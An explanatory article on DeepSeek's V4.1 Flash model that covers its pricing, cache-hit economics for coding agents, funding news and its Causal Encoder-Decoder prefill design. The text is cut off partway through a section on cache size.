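# DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: the low-priced AI model released in September 2026

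## What is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash?

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on September 10, 2026. It takes text and images as input and writes text. Anyone can use it in DeepSeek's app, and developers can pay to connect their programs to it through DeepSeek's API. The model has open weights, which means that anyone can download its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Its MIT licence lets people copy, alter and resell the model with few conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so customers can send requests to these closed models but cannot run them on their own machines.

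DeepSeek released the model after about two days of limited testing. TechNode (2026), a news site on Chinese technology, reported on September 9 that developers could reach it under a temporary name that contained its expiry date, with at most 20 simultaneous requests per account and at the price of the older V4 Flash. Testers liked the speed, but some disliked the cost. Yicai Global's *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* quoted a complaint that ten yuan, about $1.49, bought only five minutes of use. The unit price stayed the same during the test, but a faster model processes more text per minute, so spending per minute can rise. DeepSeek lowered its prices only with the formal release.

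### What a coding agent sends to the model

DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash mainly for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps rather than just answering questions as a chatbot does. They do this with an agent harness, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and runs it through the task.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and some files from the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. The model replies with a request to open another file. The harness adds that file's contents to the end of the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back, because the model retains nothing from one reply to the next. If the model then requests a test run, the harness runs the test, adds the result and sends everything again. Cloudflare, which hosts open models for other companies, says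 in its documentation that a coding agent typically resends all earlier prompts, tool definitions and history, and that often only a few lines are new.

Models process text and images as tokens, and providers bill by the million tokens. A text token is often part of a word. A model's context is the most it can take into account at once. For V4.1 Flash the limit is 1,048,576 tokens, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project whose software many companies use to run open models.

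The model handles each request in two stages: prefill, in which it processes the input, and decode, in which it writes the output one token at a time. Both stages depend on attention, the calculation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. A standard model computes a key and a value for every token at every layer. It compares later tokens against the key and passes the information in the value to those that match. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model does not have to reprocess earlier tokens for each new one.

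An AI agent needs more computation as its record grows. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a post on the main download site for open models, explains that every tool result lengthens the context, and the model then has to process each later token against everything before it.

### Cache hits and cache misses

A provider can keep a KV cache after the request that produced it ends. If it keeps the cache from step 12, the model only has to process the newest lines at step 13. Input whose KV cache is already stored counts as a cache hit, and DeepSeek bills it at a low rate. Input that the model must process anew is a cache miss. DeepSeek has worked this way since August 2024, when it began storing caches on disk. DeepSeek (2024) listed code analysis with repeated references to the same repository among the uses that would benefit.

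A cache hit requires a match from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. If a harness changes a line near the top of its instructions, everything after that line is therefore a miss. DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a guide that predates V4.1 Flash, illustrates the rule with blocks of text. If one request consists of A and B, and the next of A, B and C, then A and B are a hit. If the next request consists of A and C instead, nothing hits, because A and B were stored as one unit. The system then detects that both requests began with A and stores A separately, so a third request made up of A and D hits on A. DeepSeek doesn't guarantee hits, and it clears unused caches, usually within a few hours to a few days.

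The repeats add up quickly. For example, a task might start with 50,000 tokens of instructions and code. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step and a tool returns 1,500, the record grows by 2,000 tokens each time.

| | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total input sent | 3.56 million tokens | 49.8 million tokens |
| Input processed at an earlier step | 3.45 million (97%) | 49.5 million (99%) |
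| New input | 108,500 | 348,500 |
| Output | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Cache hits as a share of the bill | 27% | 57% |

The last row uses the price ratios from TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) and assumes that all repeated input hits the cache. New input costs fifty times as much as a cache hit, and output costs four times as much as new input. Without a cache, the 40-step task would cost about 14 times as much, and repeated input would make up 95% of the bill.

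New input and output grow in proportion to the number of steps. Repeated input grows faster because each step resends a longer record, and its growth eventually becomes roughly proportional to the square of the number of steps. DeepSeek (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that cache-hit charges often account for a large share of agent costs. This was true of the long task in the example, but in the short one, new input and output together cost almost three times as much as the cache hits.

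### Where the cache sits

While the model works on a request, the KV cache has to be close to the processor, so it is kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, expensive memory attached to AI chips. By the last of the 200 steps above, the record has 448,000 tokens. All but 1,500 of them come from earlier steps, so almost everything in the cache is for text the model has already processed.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), puts the global KV cache at 890 bytes per token. This is the part of the cache that covers the whole context and grows with its length. At that rate, the 448,000 tokens take up about 400 megabytes, and a full context takes up just under one gigabyte. That is little for a single conversation, but a provider serving a thousand such agents at once needs 400 gigabytes of HBM for their caches, on top of the space for the model itself. Memory therefore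 limits how many customers a given set of chips can serve.

Between steps, while a test runs or a programmer reads a reply, the cache does not have to stay in HBM. The provider can keep a copy in host memory (the server's ordinary working memory) or on solid-state drives (SSDs), which are slower than HBM but much cheaper per byte. This copy, called the persistent KV cache, makes a cache hit possible minutes or hours later. However, it takes up storage space, and the data must travel back to the chip before the model can continue.

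### How large the model is

V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters in its backbone, the main network, but it uses only a small part of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. According to vLLM, in each layer the model selects 6 of 384 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token requires, while the total determines how much memory the weights need.

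Unusually, V4.1 Flash uses different numbers of active parameters for prefill (8 billion) and decode (16 billion). *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) lists its predecessor, V4 Flash, at 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active. By this measure, V4.1 Flash needs less computation than V4 Flash for each token it reads but more for each token it writes, which suits agents because they read far more than they write.

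Another 196 billion parameters belong to Engram, a lookup memory. Engram turns each run of two, three or four neighbouring tokens into an address in a large table and fetches the numbers stored there. The table adds stored knowledge with very little extra computation per token. It can also sit in host memory, which frees HBM for other uses.

All of this brings the download to about 511 gigabytes by vLLM's count, compared with 160 gigabytes for V4 Flash in April. Willison, a software developer, hoped at the time to run a compressed V4 Flash on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The new model needs a server. vLLM lists 614 gigabytes of chip memory as the minimum for the full set of weights, though moving Engram to host memory reduces that. An open licence permits a small firm to run V4.1 Flash itself, but the firm may not be able to afford the hardware.

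### DeepSeek's earlier models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng founded both. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the V3 model to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, made the company famous. DeepSeek updated V3 several times in 2025. On April 24, 2026, it previewed V4 Flash and the much larger V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) described them as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic from a company that had rattled Silicon Valley a year earlier.

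DeepSeek released the finished version of V4 Flash on July 31. It kept the model's size and architecture and repeated only post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. The finished V4 Pro followed on August 13, along with separate prices for peak and off-peak hours. On August 21, DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash that could process images.

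V4.1 Flash replaced both Flash models three weeks later. DeepSeek changed the architecture and trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, a bigger change than the version number suggests. DeepSeek calls it the smallest model in a new architecture family, although it has nearly twice as many parameters as V4 Flash. A V4.1 Pro is to follow. DeepSeek first planned to redirect V4 Pro's users to V4.1 Flash in the meantime, but kept V4 Pro available after customers objected. On October 17 it replaced the launch version of V4.1 Flash with an update that has the same design and price but scores higher on DeepSeek's tests, so test results need a date to show which version was tested.

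### Tencent, the funding and the planned listing

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, is an investor in DeepSeek and a partner in the launch. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. Its first round closed in June and raised 50 billion yuan, about $7.5 billion, at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *新股消息* (2026). Liang personally supplied 20 billion yuan. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

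DeepSeek named three official partners at the launch: Tencent's agent products WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, and the coding agent OpenCode. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, that Tencent advertised an exclusive joint launch in China with a two-week discount and called the model very solid. Tencent is DeepSeek's largest outside investor, so its praise is weak evidence of the model's quality.

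The remaining information about DeepSeek's finances comes from press reports. When 刘 wrote on September 10, DeepSeek had not publicly responded to reports of a second funding round or of plans to list its shares.

- In early September, the reports put the second round at 50 billion yuan. By October 6, according to Bloomberg's sources, it had reached at least 80 billion, with demand up since the latest model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek had completed the round at $15 billion, nearly double the original target.
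- Reuters reported on September 9 that DeepSeek had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) carried the report in English. Earlier reports had mentioned a filing as soon as the end of 2026 and a listing in 2027.

DeepSeek is still small, with about 300 employees in September and 150 open positions. 金融界 reported that the company wanted the new capital for computing infrastructure, model development, and hiring and keeping staff, after rivals such as ByteDance and Xiaomi had lured away some of its researchers. If the reports are right, DeepSeek can also afford to sell its services below cost for a while, so a low price alone does not prove that the model is cheap to run.

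### The claims about price, memory and ability

V4.1 Flash costs $0.003 to $0.006 per million tokens for cache hits, depending on the hour, and far more than a cent for new input or output. The most widely repeated claim about the model, that it costs less than one cent per million tokens, is therefore true only of cache hits.

DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD storage that V4 Flash needed for the KV cache at the same context length. The HBM figure is for the global KV cache, which the chip needs during a conversation. The thousand agents that need 400 gigabytes with V4.1 Flash would have needed about 1.6 terabytes with V4 Flash. The SSD figure is for the persistent KV cache, which DeepSeek keeps for later requests. Neither figure includes the weights, which take up about three times as much space as before.

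In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek says the model already matches the leading closed models on the vast majority of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. The percentage is much harder to check than a benchmark score, since nobody has a list of all real-world tasks from which to draw a fair sample. DeepSeek concedes that the model trails the largest models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge, and the largest closed models in overall work with images. 刘 noted that in DeepSeek's own launch figures, V4.1 Flash also scored below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

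## What does it cost, and is that under one cent per million tokens?

DeepSeek charges three rates for V4.1 Flash, and only the cache-hit rate is below one cent per million tokens. The dollar prices below come from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate...* (Franzen, 2026). The yuan prices come from *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a Chinese business newspaper's report of DeepSeek's notice.

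| Price per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | $0.003 (0.02 yuan) | $0.006 (0.04 yuan) |
| Input, cache miss | $0.15 (1 yuan) | $0.30 (2 yuan) |
| Output | $0.60 (4 yuan) | $1.20 (8 yuan) |

DeepSeek charges a separate rate for each kind of token. Filling the whole context with new text costs about 16 cents off-peak. Sending the same text again costs about a third of a cent if all of it hits the cache. A 2,000-token answer adds a little over a tenth of a cent.

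DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists thinking as the default mode for the V4 models, so they write out their reasoning, as R1 does. The reasoning counts as output along with the answer, so a one-line reply can cost as much as several pages of text.

These prices still applied on October 19, two days after DeepSeek updated the model, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips. The evidence for late November is weaker because it comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several hosts sell the same models. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded OpenRouter prices of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output on November 26, two days after they had dropped to $0.03 and $0.20. OpenRouter's prices change too often to show what DeepSeek itself charges, although nothing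 in them suggests a new list price.

### Peak hours

DeepSeek charges the peak rates on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time (01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC). These periods add up to 35 of the week's 168 hours, or 21%. The lower rates apply the rest of the time.

DeepSeek says it charges two rates to balance demand, and it encourages customers to move flexible work to off-peak hours. Running a program at a steady pace all week costs about 1.21 times the off-peak rates on average, or $0.18 for new input and $0.73 for output. A Chinese company whose staff use the model during office hours pays the peak rates nearly all the time.

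The American working day is off-peak. Yotta Labs converts the peak hours to roughly 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. on the US East Coast. Both periods start an hour earlier there in winter, because China doesn't change its clocks. The first peak period of the week falls on Sunday evening in America, when it is already Monday in Beijing. In Berlin, the second period covers most of the working morning, from 8 a.m. to noon in summer and from 7 to 11 a.m. in winter.

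### When the average price is below one cent

The average price of all the tokens a customer sends and receives is a fairer test of the one-cent claim than the cache-hit price. The model has to process every text once before it can reuse the cache, so no customer pays only the cache-hit price.

Start with input alone, and let h be the share of input tokens that hit the cache. Off-peak, the average price of a million input tokens, in dollars, is:

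0.003h + 0.15(1 − h) = 0.15 − 0.147h

This is below 0.01 only if h is greater than 0.14 / 0.147, or 95.2%. At peak, the average is 0.30 − 0.294h, so h must be greater than 0.29 / 0.294, or 98.6%.

| Share of input that hits the cache | Average input price, off-peak | Average input price, peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 cents | 30 cents |
| 50% | 7.7 cents | 15.3 cents |
| 80% | 3.2 cents | 6.5 cents |
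| 90% | 1.8 cents | 3.5 cents |
| 95% | 1.0 cents (just over) | 2.1 cents |
| 99% | 0.4 cents | 0.9 cents |

If the cache hit rate falls from 99% to 90%, input costs four times as much. An agent harness can cause such a drop just by putting the current time near the start of its instructions.

Even if every input token hits the cache, the average price stays below one cent per million tokens off-peak only if output makes up less than 1.2% of all tokens, or about one in 85. At peak, the limit is about one in 300.

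Some agents do average less than one cent per million tokens. The 200-step coding task in the previous section had a hit rate of 99%, and only 0.2% of its tokens were output. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices it would cost 26 cents, an average of half a cent per million tokens. At peak prices, the average would be just over one cent. The 40-step version would cost about 4 cents off-peak but average 1.1 cents per million tokens, because new input and output make up a larger share of its tokens.

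For work that involves little repetition, the price is much further from the claim. Having V4.1 Flash summarize a 100,000-token report in 1,000 tokens costs about 1.6 cents off-peak, or 15 cents per million tokens. That is still cheap, but it is 15 times the advertised "less than one cent".

### What an agent session costs

Franzen compared cache-hit prices using the example of an agent that sends the same 500,000 tokens, such as a large repository and its instructions, with each of 100 requests. These 50 million cached tokens cost $0.15 on V4.1 Flash off-peak, $15 on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, $20 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

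That comparison leaves out new input and output tokens, which cost more. In a more realistic example, the agent also reads 2 million tokens of new input, including the first reading of the block, and writes 0.5 million tokens of output. The table uses the list prices of September 10.

| | Cached input (50 million) | New input (2 million) | Output (0.5 million) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.75 |
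| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.50 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $6.00 | $7.50 | $28.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20.00 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $38.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $47.50 |

V4.1 Flash is far cheaper in every column. Off-peak, the whole session costs about one-fiftieth as much as on GPT-5.6 Sol, and at peak about one-twenty-fifth. The gap is widest for cached input, for which DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of its normal input price and the other three companies charge a tenth. Cached input therefore makes up only a fifth of the bill on V4.1 Flash, but just over half on the other three models. Even with 96% of the input hitting the cache, V4.1 Flash averages more than one cent per million tokens in this session, at 1.4 cents off-peak and 2.9 cents at peak.

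The totals leave out cache-write charges, which some providers add when they store text for later reuse. DeepSeek lists no such charge, so including these charges could only widen the gap.

The table's totals are also based on every model using the same number of tokens. The actual cost of a task can differ, because models divide text into tokens differently and some may need more steps or write longer answers. But V4.1 Flash would have to use about 50 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol to cost as much off-peak, so these differences are unlikely to change which of the two is cheaper.

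A lower hit rate would narrow the relative gap somewhat. If only 80% of the input hit the cache, the session would cost $1.98 on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $68.24 on GPT-5.6 Sol, or 34 times as much. The V4.1 Flash bill would be 2.6 times as high as before and the GPT-5.6 Sol bill 1.8 times, because DeepSeek's customers lose a larger discount with each miss.

Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are expensive models, and V4.1 Flash has less of a price advantage over cheap ones. According to Franzen, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash already cost less than V4.1 Flash at launch for both new input ($0.10) and output ($0.30). On September 22, OpenAI listed its small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for new input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output, as Yotta Labs noted. The session above would cost $0.95 on GPT-6 Luna, which is more than on V4.1 Flash off-peak but less than on V4.1 Flash at peak. Differences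 in token use matter in this comparison, because V4.1 Flash would lose its off-peak advantage if it needed 27% more tokens than GPT-6 Luna.

### How the price has changed since April

DeepSeek presented the September prices as a saving it was passing on to customers. Every listed price was lower than in August, but DeepSeek had raised its prices sharply only three and a half weeks earlier.

When DeepSeek previewed V4 Flash on April 24, it charged 0.2 yuan per million tokens for cached input, according to Song's *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*. By May 1, it had cut this to 0.02 yuan, or $0.0028, and new input cost about 1 yuan, or $0.14, according to *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026). Output cost 2 yuan before the August price rise, according to token-plan.pages.dev's *DeepSeek API*. DeepSeek charged the same rates at all hours.

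DeepSeek also discounted V4 Pro by 75%, at first temporarily. It made the discount permanent in May, setting off a price war among Chinese AI companies.

By the end of June, DeepSeek had instead announced a surcharge for peak hours, which would bring the price of V4 Pro's output to $1.77 per million tokens, Jiang (2026) reports in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. In early August, DeepSeek warned customers that a further increase could be substantial, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026). The final peak price for V4 Pro's output was $3.96 per million tokens, more than twice the June figure.

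DeepSeek (2026) announced the new rates on August 13, together with the finished V4 Pro. The rates took effect at midnight Beijing time on August 17. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to AI models, compared the old and new rates for V4 Flash on DeepSeek's price page. Off-peak, a cache hit cost 2.5 times as much as before, new input 1.6 times and output 2.4 times. At peak, they cost 5, 3.1 and 4.7 times as much as before.

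Press reports of the increase also did not distinguish between kinds of token. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported a rise from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens during peak hours, but those are V4 Flash's output prices. The price of new input rose from $0.14 to $0.44 at peak, and cached input still cost less than two cents.

The September cut took effect at noon Beijing time on September 10. 刘 reported that the yuan price of cache hits fell 60%. In dollars, prices fell 57% for cache hits, 32% for new input and 9% for output, according to *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. The cache-hit figures differ because DeepSeek rounds its dollar prices.

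The last column of the table below applies each set of prices to the agent session described above.

| Dollars per million tokens | Cache hit | Cache miss | Output | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, May to August 16 | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.56 |
| V4 Flash from August 17, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $1.12 |
| V4 Flash from August 17, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $2.24 |
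| V4.1 Flash from September 10, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.75 |
| V4.1 Flash from September 10, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.50 |

The September cut undid the August increase in input prices during off-peak hours, returning new input to its May price of 1 yuan and cache hits to 0.02 yuan. In dollars, these prices are slightly higher than in May because DeepSeek converted at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar in the spring and about 6.7 in September. At peak, input costs twice as much as in May.

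Output cost 2 yuan at any hour in April and May, and now costs 4 yuan off-peak and 8 yuan at peak. The agent session cost $0.56 in May and now costs $0.75 off-peak. The higher output price accounts for 16 of the extra 19 cents.

The cache-hit price, which is the basis for the one-cent claim, is the only price lower than when V4 Flash first appeared. It is now a tenth of what it was on April 24, or a fifth at peak. The session's 50 million cached tokens alone would have cost 10 yuan that day, while the entire session now costs 5 yuan off-peak. Most of the cut in the cache-hit price came in April, more than four months before V4.1 Flash and its smaller cache.

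Customers can no longer get the old V4 Flash prices from DeepSeek, which has retired that model and sends requests for it to the newer V4.1 Flash. V4 Pro is still available at its August prices, and its customers would save much more by switching. The same session costs $3.41 on V4 Pro off-peak, about four and a half times as much as on V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek has changed what Flash customers pay three times in less than five months, with two cuts and one increase. It reserves the right to change prices again, and advises customers to add credit according to their actual use and check the price page regularly.

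## How does the model read input with half the computation?

V4.1 Flash processes new input with about half the computation of an ordinary model of the same depth, because most input tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. DeepSeek calls this design the Causal Encoder-Decoder (CED). It makes cache misses cheaper to serve but saves little on cache hits, which skip nearly all of this computation in any model.

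### Why an ordinary model runs every token through every layer

V4.1 Flash is a transformer, a stack of layers that process each token in turn. The model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers called the hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden state first with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with the experts, which process the token on its own.

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state to predict the next token. During prefill, it needs this prediction only at the last input token, because the input already contains the next token for every earlier position.

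An ordinary transformer runs every input token through all its layers, because each layer makes its keys and values from the hidden states at that layer. For example, to write its answer, the model needs keys and values for the whole input at layer 35, and it can get them only by running every input token through the 34 layers below.

### How the Causal Encoder-Decoder skips the upper half

CED removes this dependency for global attention, the part of attention that covers the whole context. The lower 20 layers form the encoder and the upper 20 the decoder. The model handles a request as follows:

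1. It runs all new input tokens through the encoder.
2. It computes the decoder's global keys and values directly from the output of layer 20.
3. It runs only the last 128 input tokens through the decoder.
4. It writes the answer, running each new token through all 40 layers. The decoder looks up earlier text in the keys and values from step 2.

In an ordinary transformer, layer *l* makes its cache entries from its own hidden states:

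C*ₗ* = H*ₗ* W*ₗ*

In CED, the decoder layers use the encoder's output instead:

C*ₗ* = H₂₀ W*ₗ*, for *l* = 21, …, 40

Each row of H₂₀ is one token's hidden state after layer 20, and W*ₗ* is a matrix of weights that the model learned for a higher layer *l*. The model multiplies H₂₀ by W*ₗ* to get C*ₗ*, the cache entries for layer *l*. Each entry serves as one token's key and value in that layer.

This multiplication takes little computation. Each entry has 512 numbers, so the matrix has 5,120 × 512, or about 2.6 million, weights, compared with the about 400 million a token uses in a full layer. V4.1 Flash also performs the multiplication for only one decoder layer, because the others share its entries.

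"Causal" means that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Encoders in older models such as T5 also use later tokens. *You Only Cache Once* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an encoder must reprocess the whole text whenever it grows. A causal encoder's cache entries stay valid when an agent adds a tool result to the record, so the earlier text doesn't have to be processed again.

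### Why the last tokens still need the decoder

Every layer of V4.1 Flash also has sliding-window attention, limited to the most recent tokens. With a window of 128 tokens, this attention covers positions 873 to 1,000 for the token at position 1,000. The model can discard older local keys and values, so this part of the cache stops growing after 128 tokens.

DeepSeek left the local keys and values as they are in an ordinary transformer, where each layer makes them from its own hidden states. Local information therefore still benefits from the full depth of the network, but prefill can no longer stop at layer 20 for every token. When the model writes the first token of the answer, each decoder layer needs local keys and values for the tokens just before that one, so those tokens have to pass through the decoder too.

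Running only the last 128 tokens through the decoder does not reproduce these values exactly. The local entries at layer 40 depend on the hidden states from layer 39, where the earliest of the 128 tokens depends on up to 127 tokens before it. Those tokens depend on earlier tokens at layer 38. Each layer adds about 128 earlier tokens, so an exact calculation has to start 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens from the end of the input.

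DeepSeek instead uses an approximation it calls bounded replay. The model runs only the last 128 tokens through the decoder, and their local attention does not reach any earlier tokens. The last token still has its full window, but the first attends locally only to itself. All 128 can still use the global keys and values for the entire context. The approximation affects only the hidden states of these tokens and the local entries made from them.

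*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* justifies this by citing earlier research, which found that sliding-window attention carries information over much shorter distances in practice than it could in theory. DeepSeek also simulated the replay during post-training so that the model could adapt to it. DeepSeek says the effect on response quality is negligible, but gives no scores with that statement.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* provides one outside test. SGLang is software for running models on servers. V4.1 Flash solved 453 of 480 samples on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition both with replay and without it. However, AIME problems are usually only a paragraph long, so 128 tokens cover much of the input and the result provides little evidence about long documents.

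### How much computation this saves

Count one token passing through one layer as one step. For N new input tokens and L layers, prefill takes:

- **Ordinary transformer:** N × L steps
- **CED with bounded replay:** N × L/2 + 128 × L/2 steps

For 100,000 tokens and 40 layers, an ordinary transformer takes 4,000,000 steps. CED takes 2,000,000 in the encoder and 2,560 in the decoder. The number of decoder steps does not grow with the input, so the saving approaches one half as the input gets longer.

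The exact calculation would have run 2,560 tokens through the decoder, which takes 51,200 steps. With an input this long, that would have raised the total by only 2.4%. The approximation matters much more for the short additions to a long record that are typical of agents.

| New input | All 40 layers | CED, exact | CED, bounded replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 20,000 steps | 61,200 | 12,560 |
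| 1,500 tokens | 60,000 | 81,200 | 32,560 |
| 10,000 tokens | 400,000 | 251,200 | 202,560 |
| 100,000 tokens | 4,000,000 | 2,051,200 | 2,002,560 |

CED with exact rebuilding would take more steps than an ordinary transformer to process a tool result of 1,500 tokens. The true number of steps would be even higher, because the encoder would also have to reprocess some earlier tokens to give the decoder their hidden states.

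In a more efficient exact method, each higher layer processes a shorter stretch of the input. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Xian that this is possible. If the stretch shrinks by 128 tokens per layer, the decoder takes 128 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 26,880 steps. The 1,500-token addition would still take 56,880 steps, only 5% fewer than in an ordinary transformer.

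The 200-step coding task from the first section has 348,500 tokens of new input across 200 requests. An ordinary 40-layer model would take 13.9 million steps to read them. CED with bounded replay takes 7.5 million, or 46% fewer. CED with the more efficient exact method would take 12.3 million, so most of the saving in this task depends on the approximation.

### How much time it saves

Some steps take longer than others, and a server also does work that these counts leave out, so halving the steps doesn't necessarily halve the time. Leng and colleagues timed V4.1 Flash on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, first with the decoder running on the whole prompt and then on only the last 128 tokens. The middle column below shows the expected speed-up if time depended only on the number of steps. It accounts for SGLang running layer 21, which makes the decoder's global entries, on every token.

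| Prompt length | Expected speed-up | Measured speed-up | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 1.55× | 1.32× | 24% |
| 2K | 1.80× | 1.45× | 31% |
| 4K | 1.85× | 1.50× | 33% |
| 16K | 1.89× | 1.60× | 38% |
| 64K | 1.90× | 1.75× | 43% |

The prefill speedup grows with prompt length, probably because each request has some fixed overhead that takes up a larger share of the time on short prompts. The speedup was smaller on newer Nvidia chips. With 8K-token prompts, Leng and colleagues measured 1.30× on GB200s and LMSYS measured 1.37× on GB300s, compared with 1.56× on H200s. The speedups on the newer chips cut prefill time by about a quarter.

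The model makes no predictions for input tokens that skip the decoder, so SGLang cannot report the model's probability for each input token in this mode. Some evaluation methods rely on those probabilities.

### Why the model has two active-parameter counts

The model has 8 billion active parameters in prefill and 16 billion in decode because an input token generally passes through 20 layers and an output token passes through 40. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the same explanation.

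The experts account for most of these parameters. Each expert has three matrices of 5,120 × 2,304 weights, about 35.4 million weights in total. A token uses seven experts per layer, or 248 million weights, which comes to 5.0 billion over 20 layers and 9.9 billion over 40. The rest are in attention and the other parts of the network.

The last 128 input tokens use all 16 billion, but in a long prompt they barely raise the average. CED doesn't reduce the computation needed to write output, so a program that sends short questions and receives long answers gains little from it. The server also still has to hold the weights of both halves.

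### What DeepSeek took from YOCO

DeepSeek credits the basic idea to YOCO, a design that Sun and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University published in *You Only Cache Once*. The layers in YOCO's lower half use only attention with a limited-size cache, such as sliding-window attention. The upper layers all share one set of global keys and values, computed from the lower half's output.

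YOCO's upper layers have no local attention, so prefill can stop halfway without changing the final output. In a test with 512,000 input tokens, YOCO cut prefill from 180 seconds to less than six. Skipping half the layers explains only about a factor of two of that speedup. The rest came from more efficient attention in the lower half.

CED differs from YOCO in both the encoder and the decoder. In V4.1 Flash, 18 of the 20 encoder layers have global attention as well as a sliding window, so the encoder can connect distant parts of the text before it produces the decoder's keys and values. The decoder layers also have sliding windows, so DeepSeek needs bounded replay, which YOCO does not. CED's general formula also gives each decoder layer its own matrix, although V4.1 Flash uses only one.

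Small-scale tests support the change to the encoder. Leng and colleagues trained 12-layer models from scratch and measured how many bits each needed per byte of text, where fewer is better. At about 150 million parameters, they compared an ordinary transformer, a CED and a YOCO-style model whose lower half had only sliding windows. On long documents, with 128 to 255 tokens of context, the YOCO-style model beat the ordinary transformer by 0.009 bits per byte, and the CED beat it by 0.006. With 1,024 to 2,047 tokens, the YOCO-style model's lead shrank to 0.003, while the CED's stayed at 0.006.

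The CED also did slightly better than the ordinary transformer on general text at all three sizes tested, from 90 million to 340 million parameters. The two smaller CEDs were worse at copying. When the second half of a text repeated the first word for word, the CED needed 0.106 more bits per byte than the ordinary transformer at 90 million parameters and 0.014 more at 150 million. At 340 million, all the designs scored similarly. These models are much smaller than V4.1 Flash and had a context of only 2,048 tokens, so the tests support the basic design but can't show how well it works with a million tokens.

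### Why CED alone does not shrink the cache

CED reduces computation, but in its general form it does not reduce the KV cache's memory use. *Context Compaction for World Models* (Tirmazi, 2026) explains that if each decoder layer has its own matrix, it also has its own keys and values for every token. The cache is then as large as an ordinary transformer's.

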